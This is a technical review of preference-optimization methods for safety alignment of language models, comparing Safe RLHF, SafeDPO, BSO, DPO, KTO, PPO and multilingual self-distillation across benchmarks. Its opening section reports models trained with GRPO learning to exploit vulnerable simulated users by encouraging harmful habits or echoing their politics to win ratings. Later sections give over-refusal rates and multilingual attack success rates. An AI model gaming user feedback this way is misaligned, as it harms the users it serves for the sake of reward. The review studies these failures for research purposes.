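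Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the user and rated each response for satisfaction. Half the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to responses that were bad for them. A separate judge scored how strongly each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in the political task, agreed with the user's politics. The study measured harm as the largest gap in these scores between gameable and other users during training.

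| Task | What the gameable user wants | Correlation of harm with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouragement in an existing problem, such as drinking | −0.84 |
| General advice | Approval for starting something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreement with their own ideology | +0.72 |

In the therapy task, the larger chat models mostly learned to get high ratings in harmless ways, such as asking the user questions, rather than by exploiting gameable users. Size alone doesn't explain this, because two 7-billion-parameter base models with no chat or safety training learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or no such behaviour.

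This is good evidence that earlier training can decide whether GRPO teaches harm under a given reward. Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training in particular, but chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including the one to act as a therapist. This seems to matter, because in their general advice task, telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the tendency of larger models to do more harm.

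The protection also did not extend to the other two tasks, where the larger models became more harmful than the smaller ones under the same algorithm. Even in the therapy task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started with no harmful gap and resisted for half of the training, but then became worse than the two smaller Qwen models.

The initial gap, measured before training, did little to predict the final result, even though the models that start out more harmful should become the most harmful if GRPO can reinforce only what a model already does. This may be partly because the team sampled only 100 responses from each model before training. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from such a sample, but would appear about 15 times in the 1,500 responses to gameable users during training.

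Eshuijs and colleagues never ran KTO or any other off-policy method, so their claim that other methods lack this protection is untested. The KTO paper argues instead that manipulation should emerge under any method because its root cause is imperfect feedback. Both could be partly right, if the feedback determines which behavior is rewarded and the sampling rule determines how soon the model learns it. Separating the two explanations would require training the same chat models on the same simulated users with both methods, then rerunning KTO on all 160 conversations instead of only the extremes.

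## Giving harm its own label: Safe RLHF and its successors

Most of the experiments so far gave the algorithm one label per pair. When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, someone has to decide which is better overall, and the algorithm is trained only on that decision. Safe RLHF, the method for which Dai and colleagues built the SafeRLHF dataset, labels helpfulness and safety separately and changes the training objective to use both. Later methods have matched its results with little more than DPO, mostly by using the safety labels to rearrange the pairs.

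### A limit on average harm

Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. A second model, the cost model, scores harm. It learns from comparisons of which response is more harmful, and from a separate label that marks each response as safe or unsafe:

cost loss = −log σ( c(y_h) − c(y_s) ) − log σ( s_h · c(y_h) ) − log σ( s_s · c(y_s) )

Here y_h is the more harmful response and y_s the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss again. It depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 10 to every cost wouldn't change it. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. This gives the costs the zero point that a limit on cost needs, which comparisons alone can't supply.

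PPO then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective as

average of r(x, y) − λ · ( average of c(x, y) − limit )

with the usual KL penalty. The multiplier λ is the price of one point of cost, in points of reward. Suppose response A, a full answer to a dangerous question, has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while response B, a refusal, has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. A is worth 3 − 2λ and B is worth 1 + λ, so A wins only while λ is below 2/3.

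Training adjusts λ as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the rule, with α as the step size:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α · λ_old · ( average cost − limit )

If the limit is zero and the policy nearly always gives A, the average cost is close to 2 and λ rises until B becomes the better choice. Once the average cost falls below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

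A limit on average harm can still allow many dangerous answers. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, λ settles at about 0.69, and the policy still gives A, the dangerous answer, a third of the time. The average stays within the limit because two refusals scored −1 offset one dangerous answer scored 2. A stricter limit would lower that share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

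### Separate labels against one merged label

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo scores, based on human ratings, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. But the researchers also collected new responses and labels in each round, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the objective alone.

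A narrower test used only the responses from the first round. Crowdworkers gave each pair a single overall preference, and ordinary PPO trained the model on these preferences. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Researchers checked a tenth of the merged labels and approved fewer than 80% of those, compared with at least 90% of the separate labels. The test therefore changed the quality of the labels as well as the objective.

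The cleanest evidence for the objective comes from a third test, which kept the reward and cost models but fixed λ at one of seven values between 0.01 and 100. Values up to 0.5 sacrificed harmlessness, and values of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still trailed Safe RLHF. In theory, though, a fixed λ can do as well as an adaptive one if it equals the value at which the adaptive one settles. In the example above, fixing λ at 0.69 leads to the same best policy. The adaptive rule probably did better because it found a good value that was not among the seven, or because a changing λ makes training easier.

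The team also replaced the cost model with a plain classifier of safe and unsafe responses, and harmlessness improved far less than it had with the cost model. Measuring how harmful a response is evidently provides useful information that a yes-or-no label lacks, at least for PPO.

### Helpfulness first, then safety

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model, a value model for each and a multiplier. SACPO avoids most of this by training in two stages. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe it, the first stage aligns the model for helpfulness and the second realigns it for safety. The split works in principle because the best policy for a fixed λ can be factored:

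π_ref · exp( (r − λc) / β ) = [ π_ref · exp( r / β ) ] · exp( −λc / β )

The bracketed term is the best policy for helpfulness alone, before normalization. If the second stage uses that policy as its reference model and penalizes cost with a KL coefficient of β/λ, it produces the same policy as joint training. Reversing the order of the stages should give the same result, since the factors can be swapped.

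Real training could easily break this symmetry, because the second stage may erase what the first one taught. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, in both orders, for four datasets. The second stage used the model from the first as its reference, as the formula requires. The table gives the share of held-out pairs for which the model's gap between the chosen and rejected responses had widened since the start, so 50% means no overall change.

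| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First, after stage 1 | First, after stage 2 | Second, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
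| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

With the same algorithm and the same β, training on a second objective partly erased the first on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 but strengthened it on UltraFeedback. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models stayed harmless after later training on helpfulness, but became less helpful when harmlessness was trained second. Bhandari and colleagues attribute these patterns to the compatibility of the two objectives and the strength of each one's signal. Many of the harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn.

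The order of training had little effect on the final scores, which differed by less than four points between the two orders for every objective, as the formula would suggest. Much of what looks like forgetting may therefore be the ordinary result of a compromise between two objectives. Training on both sets of pairs at once would show how much, but the study doesn't include such a run. It also used a single random seed and scored the models only on how they ranked fixed responses, not on answers they wrote themselves.

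The degree of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness varies by dataset. On HH-RLHF, the first stage of training on either one lowered the score for the other to about 40%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on helpfulness alone raised the harmlessness score to 73.5%. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper in the same line of work, likewise reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. The HH-RLHF result can't come from contradictory labels, since no pair appeared with opposite labels and the two sets shared under 1% of their prompts. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the updates for the two objectives were almost at right angles. They interpret this as a lack of direct conflict, but two noisy directions in a space of 84 million dimensions will usually be nearly at right angles.

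### Moving the limit into the pairs

Another successor, constrained DPO, relabels each pair by comparing r − λc for the two responses. For responses A and B above, it would mark A as chosen if λ is below 2/3 and B otherwise. It still needs reward and cost models to do this.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, remove those too by starting from the strictest limit, which allows no unsafe response at all. This amounts to giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. A safe response then beats an unsafe one with certainty, however unhelpful it is. Comparisons between two safe responses stay as they were, and comparisons between two unsafe ones become irrelevant, because the ideal policy never gives either. The whole constraint turns into three rules for editing the dataset:

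- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap the labels.
- If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair.

Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO on the edited pairs has the same best policy as the strict limit, provided the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt. As with DPO in general, little can be inferred from this about the policy a real training run will produce. The method needs helpfulness comparisons and safety labels, but no comparisons of harm.

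Xu and colleagues had already used DPO to train a model on pairs arranged in the same way, and discarding the pairs in which both responses were unsafe made their model safer. The first version of *SafeDPO* (2025) kept those pairs but reported the same safety score, about 97%, as the final version, which discards them. Either discarding them matters less in SafeDPO's set-up, or the published figures come from runs that kept them.

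### What the extra loss term adds

SafeDPO does change the loss slightly, by subtracting a margin Δ for mixed pairs:

SafeDPO loss = −log σ( β·h(y⁺) − β·h(y⁻) − Δ ), with Δ = 0 if both responses are safe

Here h is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The margin doesn't change the best policy, but it keeps a pair's weight in the gradient high for longer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already widened the gap between the two log-ratios to 20. Plain DPO gives the pair a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. With Δ at 10, the weight is σ(8), which is still almost 1.

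To see how much this contributes, Kim and colleagues added the same margin to DPO on three other arrangements of SafeRLHF pairs. The table gives the share of responses that a cost model rated harmless. It also gives helpfulness, scaled so that the SFT model scores 0 and DPO trained on the helpfulness labels scores 10.

| Preference pairs | Harmless, no margin | Harmless, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
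|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 51.6% | 9.2 |
| Helpfulness labels, only pairs whose chosen response is safe | 50.5% | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| Harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO's edited pairs | Comparable to Safe RLHF | 97.2% | 4.9 |

The second and fourth rows use the same loss and margin and differ only in the swapped pairs, which raise the harmless share by 35 points. The margin adds 12 to 17 points in the first three rows. With the swapped pairs included, the margin probably adds less than 10 points, since Safe RLHF scored 89.0% in the same study.

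The swapped pairs matter so much because they are the ones in which safety and helpfulness conflict. If a developer only filters out pairs with an unsafe chosen response, the safe answer is also the more helpful one in every pair that remains. A model trained on those pairs can learn to be helpful without learning what to do when the two goals conflict. The swap also accounts for most of the drop in helpfulness, from 8.8 to 4.9.

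Kim and colleagues rightly conclude that the margin alone is not enough, but DPO on ordinary harmlessness labels with the margin came within four points of SafeDPO on safety. It is weak on helpfulness, because those labels don't record which of two safe answers is more useful.

In these experiments, the harm label matters more than the algorithm that uses it, but it is useless without a rule for combining it with the helpfulness label. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both put safety first and helpfulness second. Safe RLHF applies this rule through a multiplier, while SafeDPO applies it by reordering the preference pairs. Safe RLHF counts as a new algorithm and SafeDPO's edits count as data preparation, but the two methods pursue nearly the same objective, and SafeDPO needs one fewer kind of label.

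### How the methods compare

All the models in the next table started from the same kind of 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and used a SafeRLHF dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. The last two columns show XSTest results, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Training | Harmless | Helpfulness | XSTest, harmless answers to unsafe prompts | XSTest, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |
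| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 2.8 | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO is the safest but also refuses the most harmless requests, about four times as many as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit, since a method that limits only average harm can allow an occasional risky answer to a borderline prompt. A developer concerned about over-refusal might therefore prefer Safe RLHF, even though it is more complicated. However, SafeDPO trained in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took almost ten hours, including training its reward and cost models.

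The safety gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is less certain. Kim and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with a smaller batch than its designers had used so that it would fit in memory. When five people rated 200 responses from each model, they judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's to be safe, and half of each model's responses to be helpful.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking on helpfulness. When the judges were reward and cost models almost identical to those Safe RLHF had trained against, it scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. When the judges were trained separately, Safe RLHF's lead disappeared. This is over-optimization of the kind Gao and colleagues measured, and it may also have inflated the PPO scores that Xu and colleagues reported.

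The size of the conflict between helpfulness and safety depends on how the judge defines helpfulness. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and the SFT model 4.3, but it tended to mark harmful answers as unhelpful, which makes helpfulness and safety look like the same goal. Human raters, who were instructed to ignore safety, found 50% of SafeDPO's responses helpful and 87% of the SFT model's. Under their instructions, advice on hiding the abuse of a pet counted as helpful, but a suggestion to calm down first did not. When GPT-5.1 compared only pairs of answers that were both safe, it preferred SafeDPO's to Safe RLHF's 60% of the time, so SafeDPO's safety doesn't seem to come from less substantive answers.

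### A different loss on the same edited pairs

Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) keeps SafeDPO's swaps and deletions but changes the loss. This makes it a fairly direct test of how much the algorithm matters once the data encode the safety rule.

Nguyen and colleagues start from a finite penalty C for unsafe responses. The best policy then satisfies

π(y⁺) / π(y⁻) = ( π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻) ) · ( P(y⁺ more helpful) / P(y⁻ more helpful) )^(1/β) · e^( −C·(s⁺ − s⁻) / β )

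where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Any loss from a broad family, the Bregman divergences, leads to this policy if the model is flexible enough and the data cover everything. One member of the family has the same form as the SafeDPO loss, with C in the place of Δ, so the margin that Kim and colleagues added for practical reasons follows from the penalty.

In theory, this loss should work on the original helpfulness labels without swaps. Kim and colleagues had in effect tried that (first row of the earlier table), and a penalty of 10 left nearly half the responses harmful. At the start of training, a pair whose chosen response is unsafe gets a weight of σ(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the model learns almost nothing from the conflicting pairs unless they are swapped. Nguyen and colleagues give a different practical reason for the swaps, which is that a very large C makes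 training unstable.

Their preferred loss weights mixed pairs differently from SafeDPO's. SafeDPO's weight never exceeds 1, while BSO's grows with the penalty at a rate set by a parameter λ (unrelated to the multiplier in Safe RLHF). With C at 2 and λ at 0.2, a mixed pair starts with a weight of 0.88 under SafeDPO and 2.9 under BSO. A pair of safe responses has a weight of 0.5 under both.

Nguyen and colleagues compared BSO with SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. BSO had the best combination of harmlessness and helpfulness on both models, though its lead was smaller on Llama, the larger model. With DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, BSO led on both measures on Llama. On Qwen, its best setting was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO, so most of its advantage there was in helpfulness.

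BSO's results depended heavily on its settings. The best results on Qwen came with C at 30 and λ at 0.2. Harmlessness dropped when C reached 40, and both measures collapsed when λ reached 0.6. Since the team tried eight values of C and six of λ, some of BSO's lead may come from tuning. The theory also fits these settings poorly. It implies that a penalty of 30 would give a mixed pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, so a single mixed pair would outweigh the rest of its batch. The listed settings include a cap on the size of each update, which probably helps a lot to keep training stable.

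More detailed harm labels make new objectives possible. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single safety score can make a model look safe on average while it remains relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. They give each category its own margin, which adapts during training. This requires a dataset that records the category of harm, so a developer has to collect those labels before using the new loss.

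## New topics, harms and languages

Giving each category of harm its own label or margin helps only with harms that someone has labelled. Users also raise topics that the preference pairs don't cover and write in languages that are missing from the training data. Most experiments tested models on prompts similar to those in training, so they could miss differences between algorithms that appear only on less familiar prompts.

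### Trained on cybercrime, tested on violence

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) combined five algorithms (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO) with several choices of data. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. For the safety test, they split PKU-SafeRLHF by type of harm, trained on roughly 12,300 cybercrime pairs, and tested on new prompts about cybercrime and about violence.

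A second dataset used a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the teacher. It answered the violence prompts under instructions to decline anything harmful and suggest legal alternatives. Its answer became the chosen response in each pair, and the original response became the rejected one.

The table gives OLMo's safety scores, the share of its responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. For the first two columns of scores, the model went through SFT on the dataset's own responses about both harms, then trained on the cybercrime pairs. For the last two, both stages used the teacher's answers about violence and no cybercrime prompts.

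| Training | Cybercrime pairs: cybercrime | Cybercrime pairs: violence | Teacher data: cybercrime | Teacher data: violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.5% | 38.7% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| DPO | 82.7% | 65.7% | 74.5% | 63.1% |
| KTO | 70.9% | 65.0% | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 46.1% | 39.6% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 42.5% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

With the cybercrime pairs, the algorithm matters a lot. DPO and KTO score about 65% on violence, around 25 points more than ORPO. With the teacher's answers, KTO gains 31 points and ORPO and GRPO each gain more than 50, which brings the three within a point of each other. GRPO improves by a similar amount on Llama, from 39.5% to 95.6%.

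Most of that gain comes from SFT on the teacher's answers, which reached 95.6% on its own (fifth row from the bottom). No preference algorithm added even one point. The data effect is real, but it comes from imitating good answers, and these runs provide little evidence about how well each algorithm uses a good preference pair.

The gain also does not depend on having data about the harm being tested. The teacher-trained models saw only violence prompts, yet did even better on cybercrime. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the SFT results that refusals of cybercrime do not transfer to violence, but a simpler explanation is that the models had few refusals to transfer, since SFT, ORPO and GRPO all left OLMo below 50% on cybercrime itself. The original labels only mark which of two responses is safer, and the safer one may still be harmful. Teacher-written answers about cybercrime might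 have protected against violence too, but the safety experiments did not test this.

The SFT stage could matter as much as the algorithm even without a teacher. Llama trained with KTO on the cybercrime pairs scored 70.5% on violence when training skipped SFT, and 35.5% when it began with SFT on the cybercrime responses.

### Two failures that need separate explanations

PPO is missing from the table because its results on OLMo look like a fault in the experiment. Before any training, OLMo scored 35.9% on cybercrime and 48.2% on violence. After SFT on both harms and PPO with the cybercrime pairs, it scored 36.6% and 49.5%. After PPO with the teacher's data, it scored 12.35 points higher on violence than on cybercrime, almost the same as the base model's gap of 12.28. Every other algorithm with that data did better on cybercrime than on violence.

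PPO should have started from the SFT model, which already scored above 95% on both harms. Yet all four PPO runs on OLMo, each after a different SFT stage, ended with nearly the same gap as the base model. To do that from the SFT models, PPO would have had to undo four kinds of training and produce nearly the same result each time. It seems more likely that the runs started from the base model's weights by mistake and barely changed them. PPO also fell short of 95% on Llama with the teacher's data, so it may have had other problems. But Xu and colleagues got 99.5% from PPO on SafeRLHF with a different safety judge, so the OLMo result is a poor reason to avoid PPO for safety training.

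DPO's failure is more informative. It started from the same SFT model and lost 32 points on violence, but it stayed above 95% on Llama. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between responses can overwrite what the model learned in SFT. One model also wrote every chosen response, so DPO could lower its loss by learning that model's style, a weakness Wang and colleagues found in their own pairs.

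Training settings may have contributed. DPO's learning rate was 12.5 times KTO's, which made KTO less likely to damage the model's safety. ORPO used the same rate as DPO and preserved safety, but its loss includes an SFT term on the chosen response. Razin and colleagues found that adding such a term to DPO prevented a similar loss of refusals. A DPO run with that term, or with KTO's learning rate, would show which explanation is right.

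A moderation tool, like a toxicity classifier, may pass a friendly answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar. It also passes bare refusals and nonsense, so a safety score of 99.8% doesn't show that the answers were useful.

### Better summaries that all sound alike

Karouzos and colleagues ran the same comparison on summaries, training on Reddit posts and testing on news articles. The next table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B against human-written summaries, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. It also gives the diversity of the news summaries. For each of 500 articles, the model wrote 16 summaries, and the score is

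semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between the summaries

A score near zero means that all 16 have almost the same meaning.

| Training | Reddit data: Reddit | Reddit data: news | Teacher data: news | Diversity, Reddit data | Diversity, teacher data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 83.4% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 83.0% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
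| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 82.4% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 80.2% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

DPO led by a wide margin on Reddit posts, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked it. On news, DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of each other. DPO's score dropped more than GRPO's between the two, but mostly because it was much higher on Reddit posts. Since DPO scored only 0.7 points below GRPO on news, the larger drop is little reason to prefer GRPO for news.

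The teacher's data again helped most, and SFT alone again did as well as any preference algorithm. The teacher's news summaries raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. In a further run, the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts raised it only to 62.9%, so for summaries, unlike safety, the topic of the training data mattered more than the quality of the writing. A tenth of the teacher's news data gave results within 1.5 points of the full set for SFT and all three direct methods.

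However, SFT on the teacher's summaries reduced variety, cutting semantic diversity from 0.46 to 0.07. The models also reproduced the teacher's stylistic habits. A stock sequence of phrases, beginning with "The article discusses", appeared in about 10% of the teacher-trained summaries, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's own and 0.2% of those written by people. Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing all followed the same pattern.

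The algorithm makes some difference to how much diversity is lost. GRPO kept a diversity of 0.25 and lost only three points of win rate compared with SFT. PPO kept 0.22 but lost 22 points of win rate, so it may simply have retained less of what the teacher taught. Losing diversity matters more for some uses than others. Few people need 16 different summaries of one article, and the teacher-trained models' summaries contradicted each other less often. The same loss would be serious for fiction or brainstorming. The experiments measured diversity only for summaries, so the teacher's effect on the variety of refusals is unknown.

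The win rates probably overstate the quality of the teacher's data too. In a sample of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the teacher's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time, so a model can win by imitating the teacher. The judge agreed only moderately with people on the study's third task, answering questions from Reddit. Excluding ties, it agreed with individual annotators on 62% to 80% of the answers, while the annotators agreed with one another on 69% to 77%.

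That third task also shows that such a judge can miss answers written in the wrong style. Models trained on questions to engineers seemed to do equally well on questions to cooks, and the algorithms differed by only four points on Llama. But when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one of these models focused on dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. When the team instructed the judge that answers should sound like a cook's, the engineer-trained SFT and DPO models lost three to four points, while DPO with the teacher's data gained 3.5.

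### Alike at home, far apart elsewhere

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* compares preference optimization algorithms on unfamiliar safety prompts. Its LLaMA-7B models all had the same SFT, which included no safety data, and were then trained on the same preferences. The in-distribution test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the out-of-distribution tests used BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, two other collections of harmful requests.

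The study also includes best-of-16 sampling with PPO's reward model. The safety score averages three measures: not answering harmful requests, general harmlessness, and not refusing ordinary requests. The last two columns show the first measure separately, as the share of harmful requests the model answered.

| Training | Safety, home | Safety, BeaverTails | Safety, DataAdvisor | Wrongly answered, home | Wrongly answered, DataAdvisor |
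|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.874 | 0.603 | 0.386 | 17.4% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.903 | 0.634 | 0.410 | 13.3% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 0.940 | 0.731 | 0.665 | 7.4% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.753 | 4.5% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 0.949 | 0.857 | 0.995 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.905 | 0.982 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

On requests like those in the training data, the models trained with the four algorithms score within about four points of each other, and ORPO looks almost as safe as PPO. On DataAdvisor their scores span 33 points, and ORPO answers half of the harmful requests while PPO answers almost none. The combined score understates this difference because it also counts ordinary requests, and every model accepts nearly all of those. The ordinary requests were not chosen to sound dangerous, so the test is weak evidence about over-refusal.

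This is one of the clearest cases of the algorithm making a difference when the starting model and judgements are the same. A test on familiar prompts would not have revealed the effect. DataAdvisor has 1,000 requests, so sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The published version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* also checked the results with two other judges.

Tuning may well explain at least part of KTO's weakness, though. The team tuned only PPO's KL penalty. They set β to 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, and a higher β holds the model closer to its starting point, which here was unsafe. When Karouzos and colleagues set β to 0.1 for both, KTO and DPO were less than a point apart on violence after training on the cybercrime pairs.

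ORPO did badly on unfamiliar harms in both studies, which makes a real disadvantage more plausible. The team blames the SFT term in ORPO's loss. The same term may have protected ORPO when the chosen responses came from a careful teacher. If so, ORPO depends more than the other algorithms on the quality of the chosen responses. Nobody has varied that quality while testing ORPO on new harms.

Best-of-16 sampling helps to explain PPO's success. Using the reward model only to choose among the SFT model's answers barely improved safety, but those answers were nearly identical at the low sampling temperature used. With more varied answers, the best-of-16 score on DataAdvisor rose to 0.506, still about half of PPO's. The reward model helped on unfamiliar prompts mainly by changing what the policy wrote.

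PPO and DPO were both safe, but their responses differed. On DataAdvisor, DPO scored 0.56 for adding guidance or alternatives to a refusal, compared with 0.22 for PPO. DPO was also wordier on ordinary requests. A developer might choose PPO for brief answers or DPO for more constructive refusals.

### The same languages stay unsafe

Changing the language is a harder test, because a model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained four chat models on safety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe response in the same language. They searched the same range of learning rates and batch sizes for every loss, and tested the models in the four training languages and six others.

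The table gives the attack success rate on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each language. It shows the worst language for three of the models, and the average over all ten. The last row shows results for the team's own remedy.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, Swahili | Llama 3 8B, average | Qwen3 8B, Swahili | Qwen3 8B, average | Llama 2 7B, Thai | Llama 2 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
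| None | 69.5% | 21.2% | 94.9% | 21.7% | 51.4% | 22.0% |
| DPO | 53.3% | 8.4% | 94.9% | 19.5% | 50.5% | 18.7% |
| KTO | 43.8% | 7.0% | 95.6% | 18.7% | 49.5% | 17.8% |
| ORPO | 77.5% | 11.1% | 95.2% | 19.1% | 46.4% | 17.2% |
| SimPO | 77.1% | 11.1% | 94.3% | 19.3% | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Self-distillation | 4.1% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 7.6% | 2.5% |

Each model's worst language was the same under all four losses. It was Swahili in three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, where the rate stayed between 96% and 98%. In Llama 2 it was Thai, followed by Bengali and Arabic under every loss. Bengali and Arabic were in the training data, so including a language did not guarantee safety in it.

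The one case where the loss still matters is Swahili on Llama 3. KTO lowered the Swahili rate by 26 points, while ORPO and SimPO raised it by about eight. KTO also had the lowest Swahili rate on a second test, translated from PKU-SafeRLHF, at 37% compared with 68% to 73% for the other three losses. On Qwen3, the average rates of the four losses differ by less than a point, and three judges disagreed about their order.

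KTO had the advantage on Llama 3, but it lowered the model's accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge, from 48.2% to 33.8%, while DPO lowered it to 41.5%. ORPO and SimPO lowered it by about 13 points without making the model's responses in Swahili any safer.

The attack success rate counts nonsensical or irrelevant answers as well as harmful ones, so the Qwen figures need careful interpretation. After self-distillation, 61 of Qwen3's 67.6 points in Swahili came from invalid answers and fewer than seven from unsafe ones. Without the remedy, Qwen3 could misunderstand the question, as when it treated one about prostituting a daughter as one about wedding costs and then repeated the same few Swahili words. The DPO-trained model made the same mistake. No preference loss is likely to teach a model a language it barely knows.

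### Letting the model's English teach its Swahili

Self-distillation replaces the preference pairs with the model's own behaviour in English. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. It sees the question in the local language, the same question in English, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the local language. The student sees only the local question. Training brings the student's prediction of each next word closer to the teacher's:

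loss = average over words of KL( student's prediction ‖ teacher's prediction )

The full version gives more weight to words where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs. In the table's runs, the student generates the answers, so the training is also on-policy.

The remedy used prompts in the same four languages as the preference losses, and none in Swahili or Thai. It cut the Swahili rate on Llama 3 from 69.5% to 4.1% without changing MMMLU accuracy.

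Because the remedy changes both the loss and the data, the table can't show which made the difference. Another test keeps the loss fixed and changes only the information given to the teacher. On Llama 3, a teacher given ready-made refusals led to an average attack success rate of 11.6%, worse than any of the four preference losses, and MMMLU accuracy fell to 18.6%. The attack success rate was 7.0% when the teacher was given only the English question, and 2.0% when it was given both the question and the instruction. Removing the extra weight on important words raised the rate only from 2.0% to 3.3%. Most of the gain on Llama 3 therefore came from the information given to the teacher. That information mattered less on Qwen3, where the same teachers led to rates between 10.0% and 15.6%.

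The method saves the cost of writing responses, which Qin and colleagues put at about $1,200 for the preference data. But it requires accurate translations of the prompts and a model that is already safe in English. The people who checked the safety judgements relied on machine translations of the answers into English, so they could have missed errors that only a speaker of Swahili or Javanese would notice.
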